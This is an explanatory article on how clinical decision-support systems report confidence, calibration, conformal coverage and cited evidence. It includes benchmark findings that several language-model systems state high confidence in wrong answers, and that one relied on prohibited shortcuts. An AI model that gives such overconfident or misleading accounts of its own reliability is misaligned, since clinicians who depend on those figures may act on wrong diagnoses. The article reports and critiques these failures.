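CKG Reasoner, the diagnostic program by Das, is a current system that also relies on numbers set by hand. It covers dengue (a viral infection spread by mosquitoes), malaria and influenza. Das calls it "training-free" because no patient outcomes went into setting its numbers. Where MYCIN's experts put several judgements into one number, CKG Reasoner rates each finding on four scales for each disease:

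| Scale | What it rates | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much the finding matters in practice | Critical 1, major 0.75, moderate 0.50, minor 0.25 |
| Specificity | How characteristic it is of the disease | Pathognomonic 1, hallmark 0.85, major 0.70, supportive 0.50, associated 0.30, nonspecific 0.15, exclusionary −0.50 |
| Support | How strongly it counts for the disease when present | Decisive 1, strong 0.8, moderate 0.6, slight 0.3, none 0 |
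| Contradiction | How strongly a conflicting result counts against the disease | Decisive 1, strong 0.7, moderate 0.4, mild 0.2, none 0 |

A pathognomonic finding establishes the disease by itself. Support and contradiction need separate scales because some findings are informative when present but mean little when absent. Other findings, such as one that nearly every patient with the disease has, are more informative when absent.

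The medical content comes mainly from guidance by the World Health Organization and other public health bodies, but Das acknowledges that the guidelines don't necessarily prescribe the numbers. A doctor can check in a guideline that a low platelet count is typical of dengue, but probably can't check there whether its number should be 0.85 rather than 0.70.

A finding's weight is proportional to specificity × importance × support. To score a patient, the program compares each recorded finding with the typical state for the disease. It adds up the weights of findings that match well, subtracts for contradictions, and divides by the total for a textbook case with the same findings recorded. A textbook case therefore scores 1, and a patient whose findings conflict with the disease can score below 0.

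The formula shares two of MYCIN's problems. It adds each finding's contribution separately, so findings that usually occur together can count twice. It also leaves out the base rate, so the same findings give the same dengue score during an outbreak and in a country with only a few imported cases.

### "High" confidence in a patient without the disease

The program calculates evidence completeness from the same weights:

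evidence completeness = total weight of the recorded findings ÷ total weight of all findings that the dataset collects

If a finding has several parts, such as the onset, duration and temperature of a fever, recording one of the three counts for a third of the finding's weight.

The example below uses Das's scales and formulas, but the ratings and the patient are imaginary. NS1 is a dengue protein that a blood test can detect.

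| Finding typical of dengue | Weight (specificity × importance × support) | Contradiction | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive NS1 test | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.00 | 0.4 | Negative |
| Low platelet count | 0.85 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.68 | 0.7 | Normal |
| Low white cell count | 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.42 | 0.4 | Normal |
| Fever | 0.50 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.7 | No fever |
| Rash | 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 0.2 | Not recorded |

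The weights add up to 2.55, and the recorded findings account for 2.40 of that. Evidence completeness is 2.40 ÷ 2.55, or 0.94, so the program labels its "Confidence_Score" High. But all four recorded findings count against dengue, and the evidence score is about −0.92.

A second patient has a positive NS1 test and nothing else on record. Completeness is 1.00 ÷ 2.55, or 0.39, which the program labels Low. Because the program treats the positive test as pathognomonic, it also gives dengue the maximum ranking score of 1. A doctor who mistook the label for confidence in dengue would worry about the first patient instead of this one.

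The label can also depend on other patients' records, because the calculation leaves out any finding that isn't recorded for anyone in the dataset. Suppose a clinic never orders NS1 tests. A patient there with a platelet count, a white cell count and a temperature has 1.40 of a possible 1.55, which gives a score of 0.90 and a label of High. If the clinic then tests one other patient for NS1, the first patient's score drops to 1.40 ÷ 2.55, or 0.55, and the label changes to Moderate.

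Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026) note in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* that the NS1 test is useful during the first seven days of symptoms, after which doctors should mainly rely on a test for IgM antibodies. Even an early negative result doesn't exclude dengue. In the example, a negative NS1 test from the tenth day would get the same full weight for completeness as one from the third.

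Das warns that these scores are not calibrated probabilities and that the cutoffs for the labels are not clinically validated. But a clinician who sees a score on a screen may never read the paper. The program also exports the same number as "Evidence_Coverage", and a hospital would prevent much of the confusion by displaying that name.

### Accuracy from 55.8% to 99.6%

Das tested the program on existing records from six groups of patients. The third column below shows how accurate a program would be if it gave every patient the more common answer.

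| Dataset and main evidence | Records | Same answer for everyone | CKG Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue: blood tests for infection, symptoms, blood counts | 1,000 | 53.3% | 99.6% |
| Dengue: mostly blood counts | 1,523 | 68.4% | 55.8% |
| Dengue: blood counts | 989 | 65.1% | 91.4% |
| Dengue: symptoms, platelets, white cells | 1,018 | 68.5% | 89.3% |
| Malaria: symptoms and laboratory results | 2,190 | 51.2% | 70.7% |
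| Influenza: symptoms and virus tests | 4,569 | 67.3% | 90.6% |

In the second dataset, answering "dengue" for everyone would have been right more often than the program was. The type of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the third dataset also consists mainly of blood counts. The influenza result also calls for caution, because the records include the molecular test that doctors use to confirm the infection. Das says the result is not a prediction made before testing.

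These accuracies are for a yes-or-no answer from a separate step, K-means clustering, which divides the dataset into two groups of patients with similar scores. They don't show that patients labeled High were diagnosed correctly more often. Evidence completeness is one of the four scores used in the clustering, so the amount of information on record can influence the diagnosis. If doctors order more tests for people they already suspect of having dengue, that suspicion could raise the program's accuracy. The grouping also depends on who else is in the dataset, so the results don't show how well the program would diagnose one new patient in a clinic.

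The paper is a single-author preprint, and nobody has yet validated the program's diagnoses prospectively in new patients. Das presents the results as a study of how the evidence separates patients, and doesn't claim that the program is clinically valid or predicts better than trained models.

### Finding gaps and checking the reasoning

A low completeness score shows that the record has gaps, but not which ones. In the dengue example, a patient missing only an NS1 result has a completeness of 0.61, and another patient without a platelet count or a temperature has 0.62, but they need different tests. CKG Reasoner therefore lists the missing findings that are most characteristic of the disease or could exclude it.

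The later paper by Das and colleagues describes a program that turns these outputs into explanations. For each finding, the program distinguishes between whether the record contains it, how fully the record contains it, and how well it matches the disease. The program recommends a confirmatory test only if the record lacks an important finding and a list of approved tests includes one for that finding. Doctors on the team reviewed the list.

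The program's advice can change if it treats negative and partly recorded findings as missing. Das and colleagues ran it both ways on 30 patients, checking each against three diseases. The recommended actions changed in 20 of the 90 cases, and ten recommendations for urgent review disappeared. All the changes came from partly recorded findings. A display that shows only "present" or "missing" could therefore hide something that needs attention.

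The program also records the steps that led to each conclusion, including the findings, the rule and the source of the medical knowledge. If it reports support for dengue because of a low platelet count, a doctor can look up the count and check that it is recent and belongs to the right patient. The record can be incomplete because some steps list at most eight findings. Das and colleagues call this kind of inspectable record a "proof", but they don't claim that it proves the diagnosis.

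Their checks also concerned the program's structure. They deliberately corrupted 450 traces, for instance by inserting a false patient fact or an action that wasn't on the approved list, and their software detected every one. The software compared the traces with the program's own data, so it would not detect an error in the hospital record. If the record wrongly shows that a patient has had an NS1 test, the program will not recommend one.

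## Calibration and coverage: how often the system has been right

To find out whether a system's scores can be read as probabilities, someone has to collect past cases with known answers, group them by the score the system printed, and count how often it was right in each group. For an imaginary system that has made 500 diagnoses, the result might be:

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Observed frequency |
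|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 51 | 51% |
| 70% | 200 | 138 | 69% |
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% |

Calibration is how closely the first column matches the last. This system is well calibrated at 50% and 70% but overconfident at 90%, where one in four diagnoses was wrong instead of one in ten. A doctor who has seen the table can accept "70%" as stated but should read "90%" as 75%.

Researchers often summarize such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases. The gaps here are 1, 1 and 15 percentage points, and their weighted average is 6.6 points, or 0.066. The system is off by 15 points at the confidence level where a doctor is least likely to double-check it, but the average is low enough to look like a good result.

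### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients with the outcome above patients without it. For a confidence score, it is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC.

A score can be well calibrated but rank patients poorly, or the reverse. In the imaginary hospital where 100 of 1,000 asthma patients were admitted, a program that gave every patient a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5 because all patients would have the same score. If a well-calibrated model ranked patients well and all its probabilities were then halved, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same, but 80% of the patients given a risk of 40% would be admitted.

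A care manager who has time to phone 100 patients needs only a good ranking, but a surgeon who tells a patient the risk of dying in an operation needs calibration, meaning that predicted risks match how often patients actually die. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, notes that two models can rank patients almost equally well and still differ sharply in calibration. A high AUC, which measures only ranking, therefore doesn't show that the percentage on the screen is accurate. The review also reports that studies of machine learning models in medicine omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

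### Right 86.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.65

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, a preprint by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes Decision2Care, a diagnostic program for emergency care. At each step, a model gives a probability to every available option, such as ordering a scan or settling on a diagnosis. A separate controller then applies fixed rules. For example, it orders a test if the probability that the test is needed reaches 0.5. The program doesn't write out its reasons, but it logs each question, the findings available at that point, the probabilities and the rule applied. In one patient's log, the probability of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) rises from 0.45 to 0.96 after a chest CT.

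After the work-up, the model answers one more yes-or-no question: is the proposed diagnosis the main diagnosis for this admission? The probability it assigns to "yes" is the program's confidence score.

Bao and colleagues ran the program five times on the records of 546 past emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. On average, 86.5% of the diagnoses were correct, the mean confidence was 0.650 and the AUC of the confidence score was 0.834. The score therefore ranks diagnoses fairly well, but it is not calibrated on these patients, because the mean of a calibrated score would be close to 0.865.

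For the first of the five runs, the paper gives the number of errors at several thresholds. Subtracting one from the next gives a rough calibration table:

| Confidence score | Admissions | Correct | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | 148 | 147 | 99.3% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 121 | 118 | 97.5% |
| Below 0.70, the highest 113 | 113 | 98 | 86.7% |
| Below 0.70, the other 164 | 164 | 112 | 68.3% |

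Taken literally, scores between 0.70 and 0.80 would imply about 30 errors among those 121 admissions, but there were three. Lower scores also understate accuracy. Given the overall mean of 0.65, the 277 admissions scoring below 0.70 averaged at most about 0.55, yet 76% of them had a correct diagnosis. A single diagnosis with a score of 0.65 probably belongs in the third row, where 87% were correct.

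Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question. The model rates one specific diagnosis code, while Bao and colleagues counted any code as correct if it named the recorded disease. If the model rates appendicitis with and without peritonitis as about equally likely, it may give a low score to whichever code it picks, although either would count as correct.

Bao and colleagues evaluated the score only as a way of ranking cases. They do not claim that it is a probability, and they say that a hospital would need to check the score's calibration on its own patients.

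### Keeping half the cases

A ranking is enough to decide which diagnoses a clinician should review. With a threshold of 0.70, Decision2Care answered 49.7% of the cases itself, a share called its selective coverage, and deferred the rest to a clinician. It was correct in 98.4% of the cases it answered.

The paper doesn't print the accuracy for the deferred cases, but it follows from the other figures:

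1. Kept and correct: 0.497 × 0.984 = 0.489 of all cases.
2. Deferred and correct: 0.865 − 0.489 = 0.376 of all cases.
3. Accuracy among deferred cases: 0.376 ÷ 0.503 = 0.75.

About three in four deferred diagnoses were right. A clinician who receives one should check it, but has no reason to assume it is wrong.

An accuracy of 98.4% means little without the coverage, because developers can raise one by lowering the other. In the first run, a threshold of 0.80 would have kept only 27% of the cases, with 99.3% correct. Keeping the top 70% would have lowered accuracy to 95.0%.

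The 98.4% also combines diseases with very different results. In the first run, the program kept 130 of the 148 appendicitis cases and got all of them right. These made up nearly half of all the cases it kept. It kept one of 21 pneumonia cases and none of the 13 heart failure cases. For cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder, it kept 59 cases and was wrong about three, an accuracy of 94.9% (Wilson interval 86% to 98%). A hospital that sees many patients with pneumonia and few with appendicitis would probably have much lower selective coverage.

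Bao and colleagues traced each of the four errors among the kept cases to a single imaging report that pushed the confidence above 0.70. In one, an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", but the recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis. The program had not ordered a pancreatic enzyme test. When the researchers added an enzyme result from the patient's record, the program's diagnosis stayed the same but its confidence fell to 0.62, low enough for it to defer the case. A doctor reviewing a confident diagnosis can check the log for a sudden rise in confidence after one report with little else to support it.

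### What happened when the evidence changed

Bao and colleagues also ran the program with parts of the record missing or false. In one test, they withheld the patient's history. In another, they replaced the results that confirm each disease with normal ones, such as a normal scan, or normal enzymes for a patient with pancreatitis. Each row gives the average of five runs.

| Record | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUC of confidence | Kept at 0.70 | Correct among kept |
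|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.5% | 0.650 | 0.834 | 49.7% | 98.4% |
| History withheld | 59.4% | 0.538 | 0.910 | 35.1% | 97.5% |
| Decisive results made normal | 22.2% | 0.379 | 0.569 | 4.2% | 84.3% |

Without the history, the program lost a lot of accuracy but deferred more cases, and the diagnoses it still gave were almost as reliable as before. A confidence score should behave this way when information is missing.

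False normal results were harder for the program to handle. It kept only about 23 cases per run, which prevented most of the harm, but its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones any more. The low accuracy is partly due to the test itself, because a doctor might not diagnose pancreatitis either if the scan and blood results were all normal. A real hospital could face the same situation if someone filed another patient's normal scan in the record.

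The table also shows why a simple correction wouldn't turn these scores into probabilities. Mean confidence was about 21 points below accuracy with complete records, but about 16 points above accuracy with false normal results. A formula that raised the scores to fit the complete records would make them worse for records with false normal results.

Some systems measure confidence by repeating the whole work-up and checking whether the answers agree. For MIRA-v2, a program that runs on a language model, agreement among five work-ups had an AUC of 0.827 to 0.870, depending on the model. For Decision2Care, the same measure had an AUC of 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Decision2Care gave the same diagnosis all five times in 451 of the 546 cases, including many that were wrong, so consistency does not guarantee a correct answer, as with anchor precision.

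### Conformal prediction

A system can report a set of diagnoses that should contain the true one in, say, 90% of cases, instead of a single diagnosis with a confidence score. Conformal prediction builds such sets from the output of almost any model, and conformal coverage is how often they contain the true diagnosis.

*Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* uses the method for coronary artery disease. With imaginary numbers and a target of 90%, its steps are:

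1. Developers set aside a calibration set of patients with known diagnoses whom they did not use to train the model. Suppose there are 99.
2. They give each patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If a patient had pancreatitis and the model gave pancreatitis 0.70, the score is 0.30. High scores mean that the model did badly.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90 as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
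4. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new patient probabilities of 0.48 for cholecystitis, 0.30 for pancreatitis, 0.17 for a blocked bile duct and 0.05 for everything else, the set contains the first three diagnoses. A patient with a probability of 0.93 for appendicitis gets a set containing only that diagnosis.

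If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the score for her true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the sorted list. The score is no higher than the cut-off in 90 of those places, so the set has a 90% chance of including her true diagnosis. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, but a poor model produces larger sets.

The guarantee is an average over many patients and many possible calibration sets. With only 99 calibration patients, true coverage of one hospital's system would usually lie between 83% and 95%. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, used about 500, which narrows the range. Small shortfalls in a test are therefore unsurprising, such as those in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, where coverage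 was 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%.

"90%" is also not the chance that a particular patient's set is right. A set that lists every possible diagnosis always contains the true one, and an empty set never does. Both can come from a system with 90% coverage. (A set is empty when the model spreads its probability so thinly that no diagnosis reaches the cut-off.)

### How 90% coverage can hide 60%

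Suppose a hospital tests such a system on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the same rare disease:

| | Patients | True diagnosis in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 950 | 870 | 91.6% |
| Rare disease | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The system meets its 90% target overall, but it leaves out the true diagnosis for two in five patients with the rare disease. Models tend to give low probabilities to diseases that are rare in their training data, and the calibration set hardly reflects this problem because only about five of its 99 patients have the disease. A doctor who rules out the rare disease because it isn't in a "90%" set would be relying on a guarantee that doesn't apply to that disease.

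Real systems show smaller versions of this gap. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* tested the standard method on 4,900 images from a two-class pneumonia dataset. Overall coverage was 90.0%, but it was 92.0% in the larger class and 84.2% in the smaller one.

Developers can calibrate each group separately, so that the rare disease gets its own cut-off. According to *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease, a 95% target needs at least 19 calibration patients per group. The same formula gives nine for a 90% target. With only nine, the cut-off is the highest of the nine scores, so one unusual patient can determine it. For the rare disease, the new cut-off might admit any probability above 0.02, which would put the disease in the sets of many patients who don't have it. *Stochastic Grouping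 Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026), which used hospital records, notes that methods aimed at smaller groups often produce much larger sets.

Even the average coverage guarantee can fail when a system is used on patients from a different population than the calibration set. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* used conformal prediction to assign pancreatic tumors to one of two molecular subtypes. The target coverage was 95%, but four versions of the method reached only 78% to 85% on a cohort from another source. Nearly all the prediction sets contained a single subtype, so they would have looked decisive to a doctor. A hospital that buys such a system needs to test coverage on its own patients and probably recalibrate the system.

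High coverage doesn't make prediction sets useful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets with labels that several experts had each given to the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class but often also included classes the experts considered unlikely.

### Confidence written by a language model

When a large language model writes "confidence: 90%" under an explanation, it usually produces the number the same way it produces the rest of the text. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal inside several models that tracked quite well whether an answer was correct, but the confidence the models wrote was almost unrelated to it.

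*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the confidence that models stated in writing with the probability they assigned to their chosen answer, on 2,487 medical exam questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The assigned probability scored better for every model, though only slightly for GPT-4o (0.09, against 0.10 for the written confidence). All the models tended to be overconfident. These are older models, and the larger ones were already much better calibrated than the small ones.

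Newer models still differ widely. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about real hospital records, such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system had to answer yes, no, insufficient data or medically ambiguous, cite its evidence, and state its confidence.

The expected calibration error ranged from 0.046 to 0.262. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, with 76.1% correct and a calibration error of 0.090, while Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with 73.9% correct and an error of 0.046. Three Gemini systems were right about 72% of the time but had calibration errors above 0.25. A system that is right 72% of the time and always states 98% confidence would have an error of 0.26. Chatrath and colleagues note that the Gemini systems used only a few distinct confidence values.

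The accuracy figures are approximate because most of the reference answers came from a majority vote of three AI systems. Clinicians checked a sample of 70 cases, and the vote matched the clinician's verdict in 64 of them.

In one case, a patient with cirrhosis had fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by the liver disease. Nobody had sampled the fluid, so the record could neither confirm nor exclude an infection that might have brought on the confusion. The right answer was that data were missing. Thirteen of the 16 systems instead gave a definite yes or no, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. The three that answered correctly stated 0%, 50% and 95%, so a doctor who chose the answer with the highest confidence would have chosen a wrong one.

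Stated confidence is also of little use if it rarely changes from one answer to the next. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 for 69.2% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini rated its confidence 9 for 84.0%. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124.

### Precision and coverage of cited evidence

Chatrath and colleagues use "precision" and "coverage" for something else again, the quality of the evidence in a written report. They measure each in two ways:

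| Measure | Definition | Range across 16 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision, records | Share of the record identifiers cited in the report that appear in what the system retrieved | 98.5% to 100% |
| Citation precision, claims | Share of the report's clinical claims that the cited evidence supports | 86.9% to 97.1% |
| Evidence coverage, retrieval | Share of the required parts of the record that the system searched | 68.9% to 90.0% |
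| Evidence coverage, findings | Share of the required findings that the report addresses | 60.4% to 84.3% |

These measures are unrelated to anchor precision, how many patients a rule applies to, or how many predictions a system can explain. Evidence coverage is easier to confuse with CKG Reasoner's evidence completeness, which the program also exports as "Evidence_Coverage". If a patient never had an NS1 test, CKG Reasoner's score can go down, whereas CliniCARE-Bench gives full credit to a system that searches correctly for a missing test, because establishing that the result is missing is part of the task.

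High citation precision means that a doctor who looks up a cited result will usually find that it supports the sentence, but the verdict can still be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest claim precision, 97.1%, and answered 73.2% of the questions correctly. Claude Opus 5 answered more questions correctly, 75.6%, with a lower precision of 88.4%. Across all 16 systems, those with more precise citations were not more accurate. The precision figures need some caution because GPT-5.5 judged whether the evidence supported each claim, and the five systems with the highest scores all ran on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5 itself. Chatrath and colleagues attribute the pattern to the software that runs the models.

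A report can also cite its sources accurately but leave out important findings. Gemini 3.1 Pro supported 90.3% of its claims but addressed only 60.4% of the required findings. It answered 72.7% of the questions correctly, but only 57.9% when Chatrath and colleagues excluded answers that relied on a prohibited shortcut, such as inferring that an event occurred from an administrative code alone. To catch such a shortcut, a doctor has to ask which findings the question requires and check whether the report omits any.

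## Why a well-supported rule is not a guide to treatment

A rule's percentage can be accurate, hold up on new patients and still mislead a clinician about what to do. In the Washington asthma data, 45 of the 87 records that met one rule were followed by a hospital encounter. One of its four conditions is that the patient never saw her primary care provider in the past year. A clinician might reason like this:

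1. About half of the past records that met these conditions were followed by a hospital encounter.
2. This patient meets them.
3. One of the conditions can change, because the clinic can book her an appointment with her primary care provider.
4. Therefore, the appointment will lower her risk.

The first three statements are true, but the fourth follows only if the lack of primary care helped cause the hospital encounters. It may have, since a provider might have noticed that an inhaler wasn't working. But some of these patients may have seen a specialist instead. Luo and Sward (2017), in *A Roadmap for Optimizing Asthma Care Management via Computational Approaches*, note that patients who have seen asthma specialists tend to have more severe asthma than those who have seen only primary care physicians. Severe asthma could then explain both the missing primary care visits and the hospital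 encounters, and an appointment might change very little. The count would be 45 of 87 under either explanation, so it can't show which is correct.

This reasoning would be dangerous if applied to another condition in the same system. One rule requires at least four prescriptions for systemic corticosteroids in the past year, and 58 of the 116 records that match it had a hospital encounter. A doctor could keep a patient from meeting that condition by refusing to prescribe the steroids. But doctors prescribe them for asthma attacks, so withholding them would probably put more patients in hospital. Few doctors would make this mistake, because they know what steroids are for, but it is harder to spot when the condition is less familiar.

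Treatments often predict bad outcomes because doctors give more of them to sicker patients. *Using Highly Detailed Administrative Data to Predict Pneumonia Mortality* describes a model that gets much of its predictive power from physicians' orders, which reflect how ill the physicians thought each patient was. The paper warns that it would be premature to base treatment decisions on the model.

### Asthma and death from pneumonia

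In the mid-1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe the project's rule-learning program in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. They used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. All had been admitted, and about 11% died in hospital.

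In one dataset described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), a program found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used this pattern as a rule for deciding whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept the death rate low.

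Caruana (2017) later reported in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the project's doctors thought this explanation probable. They also suggested that people with asthma notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a doctor faster. If intensive care accounts for the whole effect, sending these patients home is very dangerous. If some of them did well because they came in early, with milder pneumonia, those patients might also do well at home. The rule cannot distinguish them from patients who did well because of intensive care.

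The clinician who books a primary care appointment expects that changing one of the rule's conditions will change the outcome. A hospital that sends asthma patients home expects them to do just as well with different care. Both expectations are causal. Ambrosino and colleagues state explicitly that their models assume patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often as outpatients.

Their results show that a set of rules can look good while depending on that assumption. Among 4,352 patients the program had not learned from, one version labeled 1,521 as low risk, and 1,506 of those survived, which gives a support of 35% and a confidence of 99%. This version also met the target the project's clinicians had set. But all 1,521 patients were in hospital, so the 99% doesn't show how many would have survived at home.

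### What a hundred times more data would change

Suppose, using made-up figures, that hospitals give intensive care to every pneumonia patient with asthma and 5% of them die, but 15% would die if they stayed at home.

| | 500 patients | 50,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 25 (5%) | 2,500 (5%) |
| 95% Wilson interval | 3.4% to 7.3% | 4.8% to 5.2% |
| Patients treated at home | 0 | 0 |
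| True risk of death at home | 15% | 15% |

The larger dataset gives a much more precise estimate of the risk in hospital, but no information about the risk at home. A hundred times as many records support the rule, although support as a share of all records stays the same. Testing the rule on held-out patients wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they also received intensive care. More data could increase the danger, since a team might dismiss a strange rule based on 500 patients as a fluke but believe one based on 50,000.

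The rule is still useful for some purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating how many patients will survive should take the asthma pattern into account. The insurer wants to know what happens under usual care, which the records show.

### How the project dealt with the rule

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The team still decided not to use the networks on patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could have corrected the asthma problem but had no way to know what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

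The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the 14,199 patients. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause and recommended investigating before editing the model. Caruana adds heart disease to the list and notes that the original program had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so reading its rules had exposed the asthma problem but not these two.

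He also warns that deleting the asthma column doesn't solve the problem. Other columns, such as wheezing, partly identify the same patients, so the model could still learn some of the pattern from them. He recommends keeping such variables in the data and editing the finished model. However, the records can't show how much asthma raises the risk at home, so the new weight has to come from expert judgement or another study.

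### "Single" and "not a White patient"

Nine of the 24 asthma rules that Zhang and Luo print include the patient's race or the fact that the patient is single. All three rules for their eighth patient include race. Race and being single are probably proxies for social circumstances that the record doesn't capture.

A hospital encounter followed 39 of the 51 records with at least seven asthma-related emergency visits. For single patients it followed 34 of 37 (92%), which leaves 5 of 14 (36%) for everyone else. The gap is large, but getting married wouldn't treat anyone's asthma. Single people may be more likely to live alone, with nobody to notice a bad night or drive them to a clinic. They may also have less money or less stable housing, and the patient for whom the system displays this rule was homeless. Some of the gap could also be chance, because 14 records are very few.

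"Not a White patient" is even vaguer, since it puts Black, Asian and Native American patients in one group. It may stand for damp housing, polluted air, poor insurance or worse treatment by doctors. It could also reflect how the data were collected. The data cover only University of Washington Medicine, so people who live near its hospitals may seem to have more emergencies than people who go elsewhere.

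The missing primary care visits are also ambiguous. The eighth patient had 12 outpatient visits in 2018, none of them to the primary care provider, so this patient did have access to a doctor. Other patients may have a provider outside the system, whose appointments are not in the record.

A percentage can make such conditions look like medical findings. "Not a White patient" appears in the same list as the number of asthma prescriptions, and the 51.7% applies to the whole list. Zhang and Luo don't give the percentage for the same rule without the race condition, so a reader can't tell how much race adds. They also say each rule gives "a reason" for the predicted outcome. A clinician who takes this literally might attribute the risk to the patient's biology and never ask about the cost of inhalers or the state of the apartment.

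Deleting these rules would not make the prediction fairer, because the black-box model at Washington doesn't use them. It would change only what the clinician sees. Caruana's advice to keep a variable such as race visible and edit its effect works for a model that people can read and edit. For the Washington display, prompting the clinician to ask about housing, transport and the cost of medicines would help more.

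Luo and Sward suggest that if a condition the designers consider unrelated to risk keeps appearing in high-risk rules, the designers should find out what it is a proxy for. In their example, having had two outpatient visits for asthma might indicate a vulnerable patient who doesn't follow treatment. They propose arranging regular phone checks for some of these patients, rather than changing the number of visits.

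### Interventions attached to the rules

In the Washington system, a clinician on the development team also writes possible interventions for individual conditions, and each rule displays the ones for its conditions. For Zhang and Luo's seventh patient, one rule includes having had no outpatient visit in the past year. The linked advice is to make sure the patient has a primary care provider and to suggest regular visits. Another of this patient's rules includes being single, which has no intervention, but the rule still counts as actionable because its other conditions have them.

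The ranking formula puts actionable rules first. It gives 100 points for having an intervention and at most one for confidence, so an actionable rule at 51% confidence would rank above a rule at 95% with no intervention. This makes no difference at Washington, where every rule is actionable, but it could elsewhere.

There is a good case for this design. Luo and Sward explain that care managers often don't know the patient, have little time and may face hundreds of pages of records. A reminder that someone with repeated emergency visits has no regular doctor is useful even if nobody knows how much that contributed to the visits. Such reminders can also lead to better questions. The seventh patient turned out to be homeless, which none of the displayed rules mentioned, and Zhang and Luo suggest offering social support. Their sixth patient had several emergency visits but few asthma prescriptions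 because the patient did not want to take albuterol, a common reliever drug. A care manager might have mistaken this for neglect by a doctor, when the better response was to find an acceptable alternative.

But the rule's percentage doesn't estimate how much the intervention will help. The benefit is the patient's risk without the intervention minus the risk with it. With imaginary figures, two rules might compare like this:

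| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule confidence | 80% | 50% |
| Risk with the linked intervention | 76% | 30% |
| Patients kept out of hospital, per 100 | 4 | 20 |

A care manager who could help only 100 people would do five times as much good by choosing those who meet rule B rather than rule A. The system calculates only the first row, which favors rule A.

Zhang and Luo report that care management, used correctly, prevents up to 40% of asthma hospital encounters. That figure comes from other studies, including a randomized trial of an outreach program for children. It describes whole programs at their best, so a clinician can't use it to estimate the effect of a primary care appointment on an adult who matches a 51.7% rule.

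### What would justify acting on a rule

A primary care appointment carries little risk, and a clinician can recommend one on general medical grounds, with the rule as a reminder. The clinician needs stronger evidence before withholding a drug or sending someone home from hospital.

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial, which assigns the intervention by chance. This makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a difference in outcomes can be attributed to the intervention. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight prediction methods on the Pittsburgh project's data. They wanted any predictions used to choose patients for home treatment to be carefully validated, preferably by randomized trials.

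Testing each rule this way is impractical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in hospital encounters from 50% to 35%, a trial needs about 340 patients, 170 in each group. The Washington rule about primary care matched only 87 records in seven years, so recruitment would take about 27 years. A more realistic trial would test the intervention on everyone with frequent asthma attacks and no primary care visits, whichever rules they met.

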